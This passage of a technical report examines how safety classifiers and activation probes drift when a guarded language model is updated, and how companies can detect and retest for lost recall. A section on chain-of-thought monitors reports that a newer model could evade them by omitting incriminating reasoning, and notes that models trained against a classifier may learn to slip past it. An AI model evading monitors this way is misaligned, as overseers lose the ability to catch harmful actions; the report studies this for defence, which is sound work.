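| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

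In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these figures give because it averages the results of 1,000 random splits of the test data. The change in the last row is more dangerous because the probe missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful prompts after the update. It also flagged far fewer harmless ones, which a company might welcome.

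In all 10 tests where false positives at least doubled, recall also rose. The scores of harmful and harmless prompts had both moved up, so more of each crossed the threshold. In the invented service, the scores of harmless prompts rise while those of harmful prompts fall. Both kinds of error therefore increase, which makes this case worse than any of the six updates in the table.

The overall rate can also stay stable while the classifier gets worse on particular subjects. After the update from Phi-3 to Phi-3.5, the false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by about 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous. With the instruction-tuned Mistral model, a probe reading one of the middle layers flagged 48% of these safe questions, up from 5%.

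#### Why the scores move

Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the scores for harmless outputs explain most of the change in false positives. They adjusted the old scores to have the new average and spread, then calculated how many would cross the threshold. This estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of 63 tests on their second group of updates. When they adjusted only the average, the estimate was that close in 73% of the tests.

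A small increase in the spread of harmless scores can push many more of them past the blocking threshold. If the average harmless score in the invented service stayed at 0 but the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.1, the filter would block about 14,000 harmless exchanges a day instead of 5,000.

These results also help explain why the random noise in the simulation did much more damage than real updates. In some of their own fine-tuning experiments on Mistral 7B, Shire and Kim measured how far the average activations of harmless prompts moved. The distance works out at about 0.25 to 0.9 standard deviations per coordinate, which is not small, but the AUC fell by less than 0.05 on average in every experiment because much of the movement was common to all the prompts. Independent noise of a similar size would have moved each prompt differently and mixed up their ranking.

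The purpose of the fine-tuning also mattered. Training on general instructions raised the false positive rate to at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for making models safer, raised it to between 10 and 21 times the target. A company that fine-tunes its model to handle dangerous requests better may therefore disturb the activations that its probe uses to recognize those requests.

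#### How far the results apply

Duan often found large drops in AUC, while Shire and Kim found almost none. Differences in method could explain this. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, averaged the activations over many tokens and chose the best layer for their main results. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 examples, read a single token and included results from six layers. Better-trained probes may lose less of their ability to rank examples when the model changes, although neither study tested this directly.

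Small changes in AUC can accompany large changes in recall at a strict threshold. Among Duan's probes for harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but median recall at a false positive rate of 1% fell by 10 percentage points.

It is less clear which updates are safe. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in Shire and Kim's first group, almost all of which replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one. It did so in only two of the nine tests in the second group, which covered new versions of instruction-tuned models and later training steps. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups and had the probes read different tokens, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference. However, an anonymous study that Shire and Kim describe also found that updates to an already instruction-tuned model moved a frozen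 threshold less than updates to a base model did.

All of these models are small (2 billion to 9 billion parameters), and most of the probes read prompts rather than outputs. The tests also leave out the largest changes a company might make. A probe needs one weight for each activation, so it can't run on a model with a different number of activations. Shire and Kim had to exclude the move from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason.

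### Text classifiers

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that companies should retrain their safety classifiers at every model update. Cunningham and colleagues were much less concerned about changes of model. As described earlier, they thought it made little difference that the first two filters they compared guarded different models.

These views conflict less than they appear to, because Cunningham and colleagues were discussing classifiers that read text, while Sahoo and colleagues tested one that reads embeddings. A text classifier has its own weights, which do not change when the company replaces the guarded model. If two models give the same answer to the same question, the classifier gives both the same score. Changes in the guarded model's activations can't affect the score for a given text, which is why text classifiers are easier to reuse across models, as Duan points out.

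Anthropic's experience also does not show that probes can be reused with a different model, since each of its probes read the activations of the model it monitored. The remark about changing models was an opinion based on earlier work. The researchers did not run the same unchanged classifier on both models' outputs and compare its error rates.

A text classifier can still lose accuracy when the new model writes differently. For example, a more capable model might follow instructions to answer in an unusual cipher that the old model could not use, and the classifier may never have been trained on harmful answers in that form.

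#### Judges of older and newer models

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested text classifiers on answers from different generations of models. Each classifier, called a judge, read two answers from the same model to the same question, one right and one wrong, and had to choose the right one.

The researchers divided the models into two groups by how often they solved a set of difficult mathematics problems. The weaker group, with success rates of 17% to 26%, included Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. The stronger group, with success rates of 42% to 50%, included their successors Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers then trained judges on answers from the weaker group and tested them on answers from both.

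On the mathematics problems, all three language models used as judges were less accurate with answers from the stronger models, whichever of the three training methods was used. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes, so some of this loss could come from a harder task rather than unfamiliar writing. But retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers consistently improved their results, so outdated training data was at least part of the problem.

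The reverse change reduced accuracy less. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did about as well on the weaker models' answers as judges trained specifically for them, and sometimes better. A company that uses one classifier for several generations of models may therefore do better to train it on the newest model's outputs.

The main limitation is that these judges looked for wrong answers in mathematics. Harmful answers may be easier to recognize, since instructions for making a weapon can be recognized by their subject, while a mistake in a proof can depend on one symbol. The stronger group also contained some larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of a newer version.

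Reading text instead of activations removes one cause of failure, but a company still can't assume that a classifier's error rates will carry over to the next model. Fiedler's judge, for example, was far less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's.

### When a new model reveals less

In most of Duan's cases, a new probe could recover the accuracy the old one had lost. This works only if the new model's text or activations still contain evidence of whether an exchange is harmful. If harmful and harmless exchanges become more alike, so that P(x | y = 1) and P(x | y = 0) overlap more, even a newly trained classifier will make more mistakes.

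This may be happening to the monitors OpenAI uses to read its agents' chain of thought. They depend on the model writing down enough of its reasoning to reveal any misbehavior, a property OpenAI calls *monitorability*.

In September 2026, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The documentation also says that a monitor with access to the full record did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

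OpenAI's safety overview concludes that models in Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do rather than how it usually behaves. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

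OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. If the model can't do that, it has to leave out the incriminating reasoning to evade a monitor, which is practical only for tasks that require little written reasoning. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to simpler tasks. But harmful actions can also be simple. For example, an agent may delete a file without writing a plan, which leaves very little text for this kind of monitor to check.

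A company can also make a classifier's verdicts less informative by training a model against them. The model may learn to avoid whatever the classifier recognizes while still producing harmful outputs.

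## Detecting lost accuracy without labels

A filter's recall can fall on the day a company changes its model, but the labels needed to detect the loss arrive later. In the invented service, reviewers read 10,000 outputs a day from just below the threshold and normally find less than one miss a day, so several days could pass before they could distinguish a fall in recall from chance. Some labels take even longer. Bad financial advice, for example, may look reasonable until the customer loses money.

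In the meantime, the company can watch quantities that need no labels, such as the number of exchanges the filter flags. A change in one of them can be an early warning, but it does not show whether the filter has become less accurate.

### Five signals and their blind spots

| Signal | A change it can reveal | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Harmless exchanges score higher, so many more cross the threshold | Harmful exchanges score lower, but the number of false alarms stays the same |
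| Score distribution | Harmless scores move without crossing the threshold | Only the few harmful exchanges score lower |
| Embeddings | The new model writes in an unfamiliar style that gets the same scores | A familiar text becomes harmful because the facts behind it have changed |
| Confidence | More exchanges fall close to the line between harmful and harmless | The classifier makes mistakes with high confidence |
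| Disagreement between classifiers | One classifier stops recognizing a harm that another still flags | Both classifiers miss the same outputs |

The embeddings here are the ones the classifier computes while producing its score. Confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its own verdict. It can be misleading, because the confidence of the classifier that Sahoo and colleagues disrupted stayed high even when its verdicts were no better than chance. A company should also count exchanges that received no score, because some reasoning models used as monitors return an empty answer when they run out of tokens.

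Disagreement between two classifiers is most useful when a model change affects one more directly than the other, as with a probe and a text classifier. If the two used to disagree about 1 exchange in 1,000 and now disagree about 1 in 200, the probe may have lost accuracy. The text classifier could also be the cause, so someone has to read the exchanges on which they disagree.

The flag rate is the easiest signal to watch. In the previous section's example, the new model raised the number of flags from about 5,100 to about 26,000 a day, which nobody would overlook. A different model could reduce recall just as much without moving the flag rate. Suppose harmless exchanges score 0.3 higher on average but their scores are less spread out, while harmful exchanges score 1 lower:

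| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless score | 0 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of harmless scores | 1 | 0.909 |
| Average harmful score | 4.93 | 3.93 |
| Exchanges flagged per day | about 5,095 | about 5,074 |
| Harmful exchanges released per day | 5 | 26 |

The threshold is still 3.29 standard deviations above the average harmless score, so the filter still blocks about 5,000 harmless exchanges. Recall has fallen from 95% to 74%, but the number of flags has dropped by only 21, well within the normal daily variation of about 70.

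### The sliding-window Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The company could detect this change by looking at all the scores instead of only those above the threshold. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* compares a set of recent scores with a reference set from a period when the filter was working well. For any score x, let F(x) be the share of scores at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

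D = maximum over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

In a *sliding window*, each new score replaces the oldest of the recent ones, and the program recalculates D. The reference set stays fixed because a slow change could go unnoticed if the set were also updated with recent scores.

With the old model above, 50% of harmless exchanges score 0 or less, compared with 37% with the new one. This gap of 0.13 is about the largest at any score, so D is about 0.13. If two samples of 1,000 scores come from the same distribution, D exceeds about 0.061 only 5% of the time, so a window of 1,000 scores would almost certainly reveal the shift. The invented service receives that many exchanges in about nine seconds.

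However, the test would be reacting to the harmless scores. If these stayed the same and only the harmful scores fell by 1, recall would still drop to 74%. But only 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, so D would change by about 0.000004. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance would take more than 100 billion exchanges, or over 30 years of the service's traffic. A test on all traffic can therefore warn of lost recall only if the cause of the loss also changed the harmless exchanges.

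### Maximum mean discrepancy

Two texts can have the same score for different reasons, so a change in the model's writing may not show up in the scores. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares embeddings instead. It starts with a measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b:

k(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 if the embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ determines how quickly it falls. If x and x′ are different reference embeddings, and y and y′ are different recent ones, then:

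MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 within each group. If the groups come from the same distribution, the average similarity between them will also be about 0.6, and MMD² will be close to zero. If the average similarity between them is only 0.4, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

The company can set an alarm threshold by repeatedly splitting its reference embeddings at random into two groups and calculating MMD² for each split. A natural choice is the value that only 5% of these splits exceed.

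MMD can detect a new writing style even when every score stays the same, but this also makes it prone to alarms about changes that don't affect the filter's accuracy. For example, it may raise an alarm when a model starts using more bullet points.

### Repeated tests and betting

A test with a 5% false alarm rate is misleading if a company runs it continually. If it tests one separate batch of scores a day and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is:

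1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Consecutive sliding windows share most of their scores, so their false alarms tend to cluster. The total risk of a false alarm therefore grows more slowly, but it still grows for as long as the monitor runs. The company could use a stricter threshold, but it would have to decide in advance how long to monitor, and a very strict threshold delays detection of real changes.

*Sequential betting tests* control the risk over an unlimited period. The program starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, before each new observation, that the observation will differ from the reference average in a particular direction. Its wealth after observation t is:

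W(t) = W(t − 1) × [1 + λ(t) × (T(t) − μ₀)]

Here T(t) is the new observation, for example a score between 0 and 1, and μ₀ is the average when nothing has changed. The size of the bet, λ(t), can depend only on earlier observations. If the average is still μ₀, no betting strategy makes money on average, and *Ville's inequality* implies that the program's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A company that raises an alarm only when the wealth reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it keeps monitoring.

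If scores rise to 0.2 above the reference average and λ is 1, wealth grows by 20% with each score and passes $20 after the 17th. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) extends this approach to comparing two unknown distributions. Its tests don't need a fixed sample size, so they can stop early when the difference is large and continue when it is small.

The 5% limit depends on knowing μ₀ exactly, and it covers only alarms raised when the data have not changed. Harmless changes, such as more homework questions during the school term, can still trigger an alarm.

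### Leong's 800 detection tests

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried the sliding-window Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small, with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion. Each classifier scored a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

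- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- prompts in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a string of characters added to fool a classifier

Leong ran every combination with 20 random seeds and two window sizes (100 and 200 scores), for a total of 800 tests. To set each classifier's alarm threshold, Leong recorded the highest D in each of 50 streams of harmless prompts and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

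A detection counted only if the alarm came after the new prompts began and a paired control stream without a shift raised no alarm. The monitor met this standard in 694 tests, or 86.8%. With the smaller window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

All 106 failures were false alarms. In 68 tests the monitor raised an alarm before the shift, and in 45 it raised one on the control stream (7 tests had both). False alarm rates on the control streams ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. The true rates may be higher because some of the control prompts were also used to set the thresholds.

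The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. The monitor needed about 28 prompts to detect paraphrased harm with DeBERTa but about 86 with ShieldGemma. For prompts with added characters, it needed about 37 with DeBERTa and about 28 with ShieldGemma. A company therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier will apply to another.

As Leong states, the study measured how well the monitor detects changed scores, not lost accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a classifier that recognized every harmful prompt would trigger an alarm, because its scores would rise. In the test with long texts, the software also kept only the first 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 prompts the harmful passage never reached the classifiers.

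Leong also tested the other methods on a smaller set of 120 streams. MMD detected the shift in every stream as soon as its window contained only new prompts, but its false alarm rate was 10% for Llama Guard. The betting test detected every shift and raised no false alarms in 40 streams, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 8.8%.

An earlier version of the paper presented the betting test as better at finding weak shifts. Leong withdrew that claim after discovering that the betting test had received more reference data than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. When both had the same 500 reference scores, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was faster, averaging 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for the betting test.

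#### Mixed traffic and rare harm

The reference prompts in the main tests all came from one dataset, but a real service receives many kinds of harmless traffic. Leong therefore ran a test that combined safety-test prompts, chatbot conversations, code, creative writing and conversations with several turns. The false alarm rate for DeBERTa, the only classifier in this experiment, rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

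Creative writing caused most of the increase. Leong had already removed the prompts that DeBERTa scored as harmful, including 62% of the creative ones, so the problem could be worse in practice.

Real harmful traffic is also much rarer than in these streams. In a simulation where shifted prompts made up only part of the stream, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needed a share of at least 20% to reach a detection rate of 80%. CUSUM and EWMA, which accumulate small deviations over time, needed only 4%, after about 900 scores. But 4% of the invented service's traffic is 400,000 exchanges a day, or 4,000 times the number of harmful ones it receives. It is also unclear how reliable CUSUM is on mixed traffic, because its false alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run and hardly changed in another.

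#### A correction that failed silently

After an alarm, a company might want to adjust its classifier without waiting for labels. Leong tried to do this with *conformal prediction*, in which the classifier gives a set of possible labels instead of one. The set can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither, and the service can send the output to a reviewer unless the set contains exactly one label. Labelled calibration examples determine how unlikely a label must be before the method leaves it out. Leong aimed for 90% *coverage*, meaning that the set includes the correct label 90% of the time.

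Coverage can fall if the new data differ from the calibration examples. The standard correction gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new data:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Leong estimated this ratio with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. Old examples that resemble the new data get large weights, and those that look nothing like it get weights near zero. Leong kept every weight between 0.1 and 10 to avoid extreme values.

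The correction had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but the regression had only a few hundred examples to learn from, so it could separate old examples from new ones perfectly. Every calibration example therefore received the minimum weight of 0.1, which is nearly the same as not weighting them.

The failure produced no error message. It could even look like success to someone who checked the *effective sample size*, a common measure of how many examples the weighted data are worth:

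effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

For 300 weights of 0.1, this is 30² / 3 = 300, the highest possible value. Engineers normally worry when it is low.

Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 numbers using *principal component analysis*, which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. The regression could no longer separate the two groups perfectly, and the weights became useful. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the correction failed again for both models. Leong did not measure how much coverage the correction recovered on other kinds of shift.

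The coverage figures have two weaknesses. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the labels changed along with the text. The correction does not account for that change in labels. Leong also did not record how often the sets contained both labels. A method that always returned both would have 100% coverage but would send every exchange to a reviewer.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

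Other methods try to estimate a change's effect as well as detect it. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced *black-box shift estimation*, which uses a classifier's verdicts on new data to estimate how common each label has become. With two labels, this amounts to the Rogan-Gladen formula for correcting for an imperfect judge's errors.

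The method works even with an inaccurate classifier, but it needs two assumptions. First, the change must be a pure label shift, meaning harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same as before. Second, the classifier's *confusion matrix*, the table of how often it gives each verdict for each true label, must be invertible. For two labels, this means recall and the false positive rate must differ.

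A new model can easily violate the first assumption. In the previous section's example, flags rose to about 26,000 a day because harmless exchanges scored higher. Black-box shift estimation would attribute the rise to more harmful traffic and estimate more than 20,000 harmful exchanges a day, although the true number is still 100.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces *average thresholded confidence*, which directly estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of a labelled test set correctly. The method finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed. If only 80% of the new examples exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 80%. In the paper's experiments, mostly on images, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But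 the method relies on confidence being as closely related to accuracy on the new data as on the old, so it fails if a classifier becomes confidently wrong.

### The suitability filter

Companies may not need an exact estimate of accuracy if they can show that it has not fallen too far. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this, which compares a classifier's estimated accuracy on unlabelled new data with its estimated accuracy on a test set. Despite its name, the test doesn't block anything.

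The researchers first calculate 12 features of each prediction, such as the highest probability the classifier gives to any label and the gap between its top two scores. A logistic regression, trained on separate labelled examples from the original data, uses these features to estimate the probability that each prediction is correct. Averaging these probabilities within each dataset gives an estimated accuracy for the test set, μ_test, and for the new data, μ_new.

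The next step is a *non-inferiority test*. An ordinary test starts by assuming that nothing has changed, so a small sample will often fail to reveal a problem. The suitability filter starts by assuming that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, m:

μ_new < μ_test − m

It returns "suitable" only if the data are strong enough to reject this assumption, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". For example, if the estimated accuracy is 92% on the test set and the margin is 5 percentage points, the result is "suitable" only if the estimate for the new data is significantly above 87%.

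The researchers tested the method with a margin of zero in nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images. In about 8,400 of these, true accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the new data, and the method never returned "suitable". It made some mistakes when the drop was smaller. On a dataset of toxic comments, the closest of their tests to a safety filter, 93.3% of its decisions were correct, but that test used only data from the original distribution.

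The test's 5% limit on wrongly returning "suitable" holds only if the estimated probabilities are accurate on the new data as well as the old, or if the company knows how wrong they are. In the second case, it can adjust the margin:

m′ = m + (error on the test set) − (error on the new data)

Each error is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. Suppose the estimated and true accuracy are both 92% on the test set, but on the new data the estimate is 90% and the true accuracy is 84%. The adjusted margin is 5 + 0 − 6 = −1, so the classifier passes only if the new estimate is above 93%. At 90% it fails, which is correct because its true accuracy has fallen by 8 points. But the company needs labels for some of the new data to discover the 6-point error. The researchers did not adjust the margin in their own experiments.

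Pouget and colleagues also limit their method to covariate shift and to users who are not trying to deceive it. The bigger problem for a filter against rare harms is that the method tests overall accuracy. The invented service's filter could stop catching harmful exchanges altogether and still pass the test with almost any margin, because so few exchanges are harmful.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

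*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a method designed for safety classifiers. It estimates how often a classifier's verdicts differ from those the company's own policy would give. Sandoval and Topcu wrote a policy and had a language model, GPT-5-Nano, apply it to thousands of exchanges. They then trained probes on the classifier's activations to predict whether its verdict on each exchange would match GPT-5-Nano's.

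Using separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, rather than a single shared probe, improved agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons. The probes were separated because misses and false alarms may leave different traces in the activations.

The system reverses a verdict if a probe estimates that it is more likely wrong than right. This raised agreement with the policy in all six combinations of three classifiers and two datasets. The largest improvement was from 78.7% to 92.0%. The system caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the classifiers had passed.

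The corrected classifiers also wrongly blocked between 2.6% and 8.8% of the safe exchanges. Even the lowest rate would mean 260,000 wrongful blocks a day in the invented service. A company with so little harmful traffic would need much stronger evidence before changing a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe".

The same probes can monitor for drift. The system tracks how often the estimated probability of a correct verdict falls below 50% and below 95%, and raises an alarm if either rate rises well above its usual level. In the main test, the researchers gradually added one new category of harm to the traffic, up to 30% of the total. They ran this test ten times for each of ten categories. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic.

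On traffic without drift, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's ordinary scores raised none, and it also detected all 100 shifts, though slightly later (at 13.4% of traffic). The evidence that the probes make a better alarm is therefore weak. The researchers' adaptation of average thresholded confidence raised an alarm in all 90 runs without drift, because the share of low-confidence exchanges had risen slightly, from 6.1% to 7.3%.

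#### What happened after an alarm

In a separate set of 100 runs, the researchers responded to each alarm by labelling 300 recent exchanges, retraining the probes and checking them on another 300. They accepted the new probes if recall and the rate of wrongful blocks were no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift. If the probes failed, they labelled more exchanges and tried again, making up to four attempts.

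They repaired the system this way in 79 runs, 64 of them at the first attempt. But recall improved in only 44 of the 79, and the median gain across all 79 was 1.4 points. In many cases the old probes had probably lost little accuracy, and the labels mainly confirmed this.

The monitor can become less sensitive after repeated repairs. In another experiment, the researchers introduced several categories of harm in turn, adding each one to the reference traffic after a successful repair. In two of the five sequences, the monitor eventually failed to react to a new category. Because labelling took place only after an alarm, the researchers could not tell whether the missed drift had reduced accuracy.

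The method requires access to the classifier's activations. Its accuracy estimates also assume that the probes are well calibrated on current traffic. If S is the estimated probability that a verdict is correct, then, for each kind of verdict:

average of S = share of verdicts that are correct

Sandoval and Topcu point out that drift can break this relationship, and that a loss of accuracy can go undetected if it leaves the two counts unchanged. They also used artificial drift and ran the monitoring tests on only one classifier, Llama Guard 3.

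### Why unlabelled data cannot establish accuracy

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data have changed. Suppose that 90 of the outputs the invented service releases today recommend the same software package. The package could be safe, or criminals could have taken it over this morning to steal the passwords of anyone who installs it. The outputs would be identical in either case, so no method could tell the two cases apart from the outputs alone.

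| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges flagged | 5,095 | 5,095 |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges released | 5 | 95 |
| Recall | 95% | 50% |

Every score, embedding and confidence level is also the same in both worlds, and any two classifiers that read the text will disagree about the same exchanges. Any estimate of recall that a company calculates from this information will therefore be the same too, so it must be wrong in at least one world. Collecting more unlabelled exchanges would not help.

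Assumptions can rule out one of the worlds. Black-box shift estimation assumes that harmless exchanges look the same as before, which rules out a sudden run of recommendations for one package in World A. The suitability filter assumes that its estimated probabilities are still accurate, which can't be true in both worlds. These assumptions may be reasonable, but the company can't check them without labels.

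The company should therefore respond to an alarm by labelling recent exchanges, including a random sample and some from just below the threshold. It should also keep labelling when there is no alarm, since recall can fall without triggering one.

Automatically adjusting a filter's threshold to restore its usual flag rate can reduce recall. Suppose the invented service responded to the previous section's jump in flags by raising its threshold to 3.79, so that it again blocked about 5,000 harmless exchanges a day. The flag rate would look normal again. But harmful exchanges now score lower than before, so recall would fall from 74% to about 56%, and the service would release 44 harmful outputs a day instead of 26.

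## Retesting a filter for a new model version

Unlabelled traffic can't establish how accurate a filter is, so a company that changes its model needs labelled outputs from the new version. It should collect most of them before release, because a filter that has lost recall will let harmful outputs through from the first day. A full retest has nine steps:

| Step | What the company does | Failure it catches |
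|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the change | Lists every difference in weights, instructions, tools, context length and filter software | A change that nobody mentioned to the filter's engineers |
| 2. Generate fresh outputs | Runs harmful and harmless requests through the new model with blocking switched off | Harmful answers in a form the old model never produced |
| 3. Label them | Has reviewers apply the current policy without knowing which model wrote each output | An apparent change in accuracy that really comes from the labels |
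| 4. Compare error rates | Measures recall and the false positive rate for both versions, overall and by subject | Lost recall, or extra false alarms in one subject |
| 5. Refit or retrain | Corrects the scale of the scores, or trains the classifier on new outputs | Harmful and harmless scores that overlap more than before |
| 6. Reset the threshold | Weighs both kinds of error on outputs it did not use for training | A threshold that suits only the old scores |
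| 7. Run in shadow | Records verdicts on live traffic without acting on them | False alarms, delays and missing scores that the test set did not reveal |
| 8. Release in stages | Gives the new version a small share of traffic, then more | Problems that appear only when users and attackers respond |
| 9. Audit more heavily | Reads a larger share of released outputs in the first weeks | Harmful outputs unlike any in the test set |

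Sahoo and colleagues want companies to retrain their classifiers at every model update. They believe, without citing evidence, that few companies collect labelled data as often as they update their models. Real updates had much more varied effects than the drift the researchers simulated, so it makes more sense to retest at every update and retrain when the results call for it.

### What a text classifier and a probe need

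A text classifier's results depend only on the text it is given, so a company that reruns its old test outputs through an unchanged classifier will get the same results as before, even if the classifier misses half of the new model's harmful answers. The company should test the classifier on new outputs, generated by the new model with the instructions, tools and input lengths it will have in service. If the error rates are no worse than before, the company can keep using the classifier unchanged.

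Retesting a probe requires activations from the new model. The company can get some of these by running old labelled exchanges through that model. The labels still apply because they describe the text, and the probe's scores will show whether it still detects familiar kinds of harm. But the old exchanges contain none of the new model's own answers, so the company also needs to test the probe on fresh outputs.

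Training a replacement probe is fairly easy. Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of their training exchanges for a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and found that adding more did not help. They used a text classifier's probabilities as labels, which worked about as well as the original labels. A company with a good text classifier can therefore use it to label exchanges for a new probe, although the probe may learn the classifier's mistakes.

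If the filter is a cascade, the company has to test the stages together. In Anthropic's final system, for example, a shift in the probe's scores could change both the system's verdicts and its running cost.

### How many new outputs are enough

Suppose a filter caught 95% of the old model's harmful outputs, and the company wants to know whether recall has fallen to 90%. It plans a test that would wrongly report a change 5% of the time if nothing had changed, and would detect a real fall to 90% in 80% of cases. If p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates, the number of harmful outputs it needs from each version is about:

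n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. Larger losses can be detected with far fewer outputs. Detecting a fall from 95% to 74%, as in the invented service, takes about 43 outputs per version, while a fall to 93% takes about 2,200. With 50 outputs per version, the company would detect a fall to 90% only about one time in six, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence against such a fall.

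The formula assumes that the outputs are independent. If red-teamers produced the 430 outputs using 43 attacks ten times each, and verdicts on outputs from the same attack had a correlation of 0.3, the set would provide only as much information as about 116 independent outputs. Testers therefore learn more from many different attacks than from many versions of a few.

Harmful outputs are also hard to obtain from a model that usually refuses. Collecting 430 of them would take about 4,300 red-team prompts if 10% of prompts produced a harmful answer, and about 43,000 if 1% did. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and red-teaming, so prompts that produced enough harmful outputs from the older model may produce too few from the newer one.

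Engineers could use a version of the new model without safety training to produce more test outputs, but its answers may differ from those an attacker would get from the released version. Companies' existing capability tests are another possible source. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards and found it somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of the company's cybersecurity tests. Such results can also help a company decide which subjects need the most test outputs.

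Measuring false positives takes more outputs but much less labelling. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% takes about 47,000 harmless outputs per version. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so reviewers need to read only the few dozen outputs the filter flags. Some subjects, such as graduate-level chemistry, need their own tests because a sample of that size may contain very few questions about them.

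### The threshold-reset trap

In the previous section's example, raising the threshold to 3.79 returned the invented service's false positive rate to 0.05% but cut recall from 74% to about 56%. The filter would then flag about 5,056 exchanges a day, compared with 5,095 before the model changed, so a dashboard that tracked only the number of flags would make the fix look successful despite the lower recall.

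If one harmful release is still as bad as 1,700 wrongful blocks, the company's options are:

| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Harmful exchanges released per day | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.29 | Restores 95% recall | about 367,000 | 5 | about 376,000 |
| 3.29 | Unchanged | about 26,000 | 26 | about 70,000 |
| 3.40 | Minimizes the loss | about 19,000 | 30 | about 69,000 |
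| 3.79 | Restores the 0.05% false positive rate | about 5,000 | 44 | about 80,000 |

Even at the best threshold, the loss is about five times the original 13,500, because the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges now overlap more. Moving the threshold can't separate them, so the company has to retrain the classifier or add another one.

Raising the threshold would fix the filter if all the scores had risen by the same amount. If harmful and harmless exchanges both scored 0.5 higher, a threshold of 3.79 would restore both the 95% recall and the 0.05% false positive rate. Shire and Kim's frozen probes were often close to this case. The flag rate doesn't show whether the scores shifted this way, so the company needs labelled harmful outputs before it changes the threshold.

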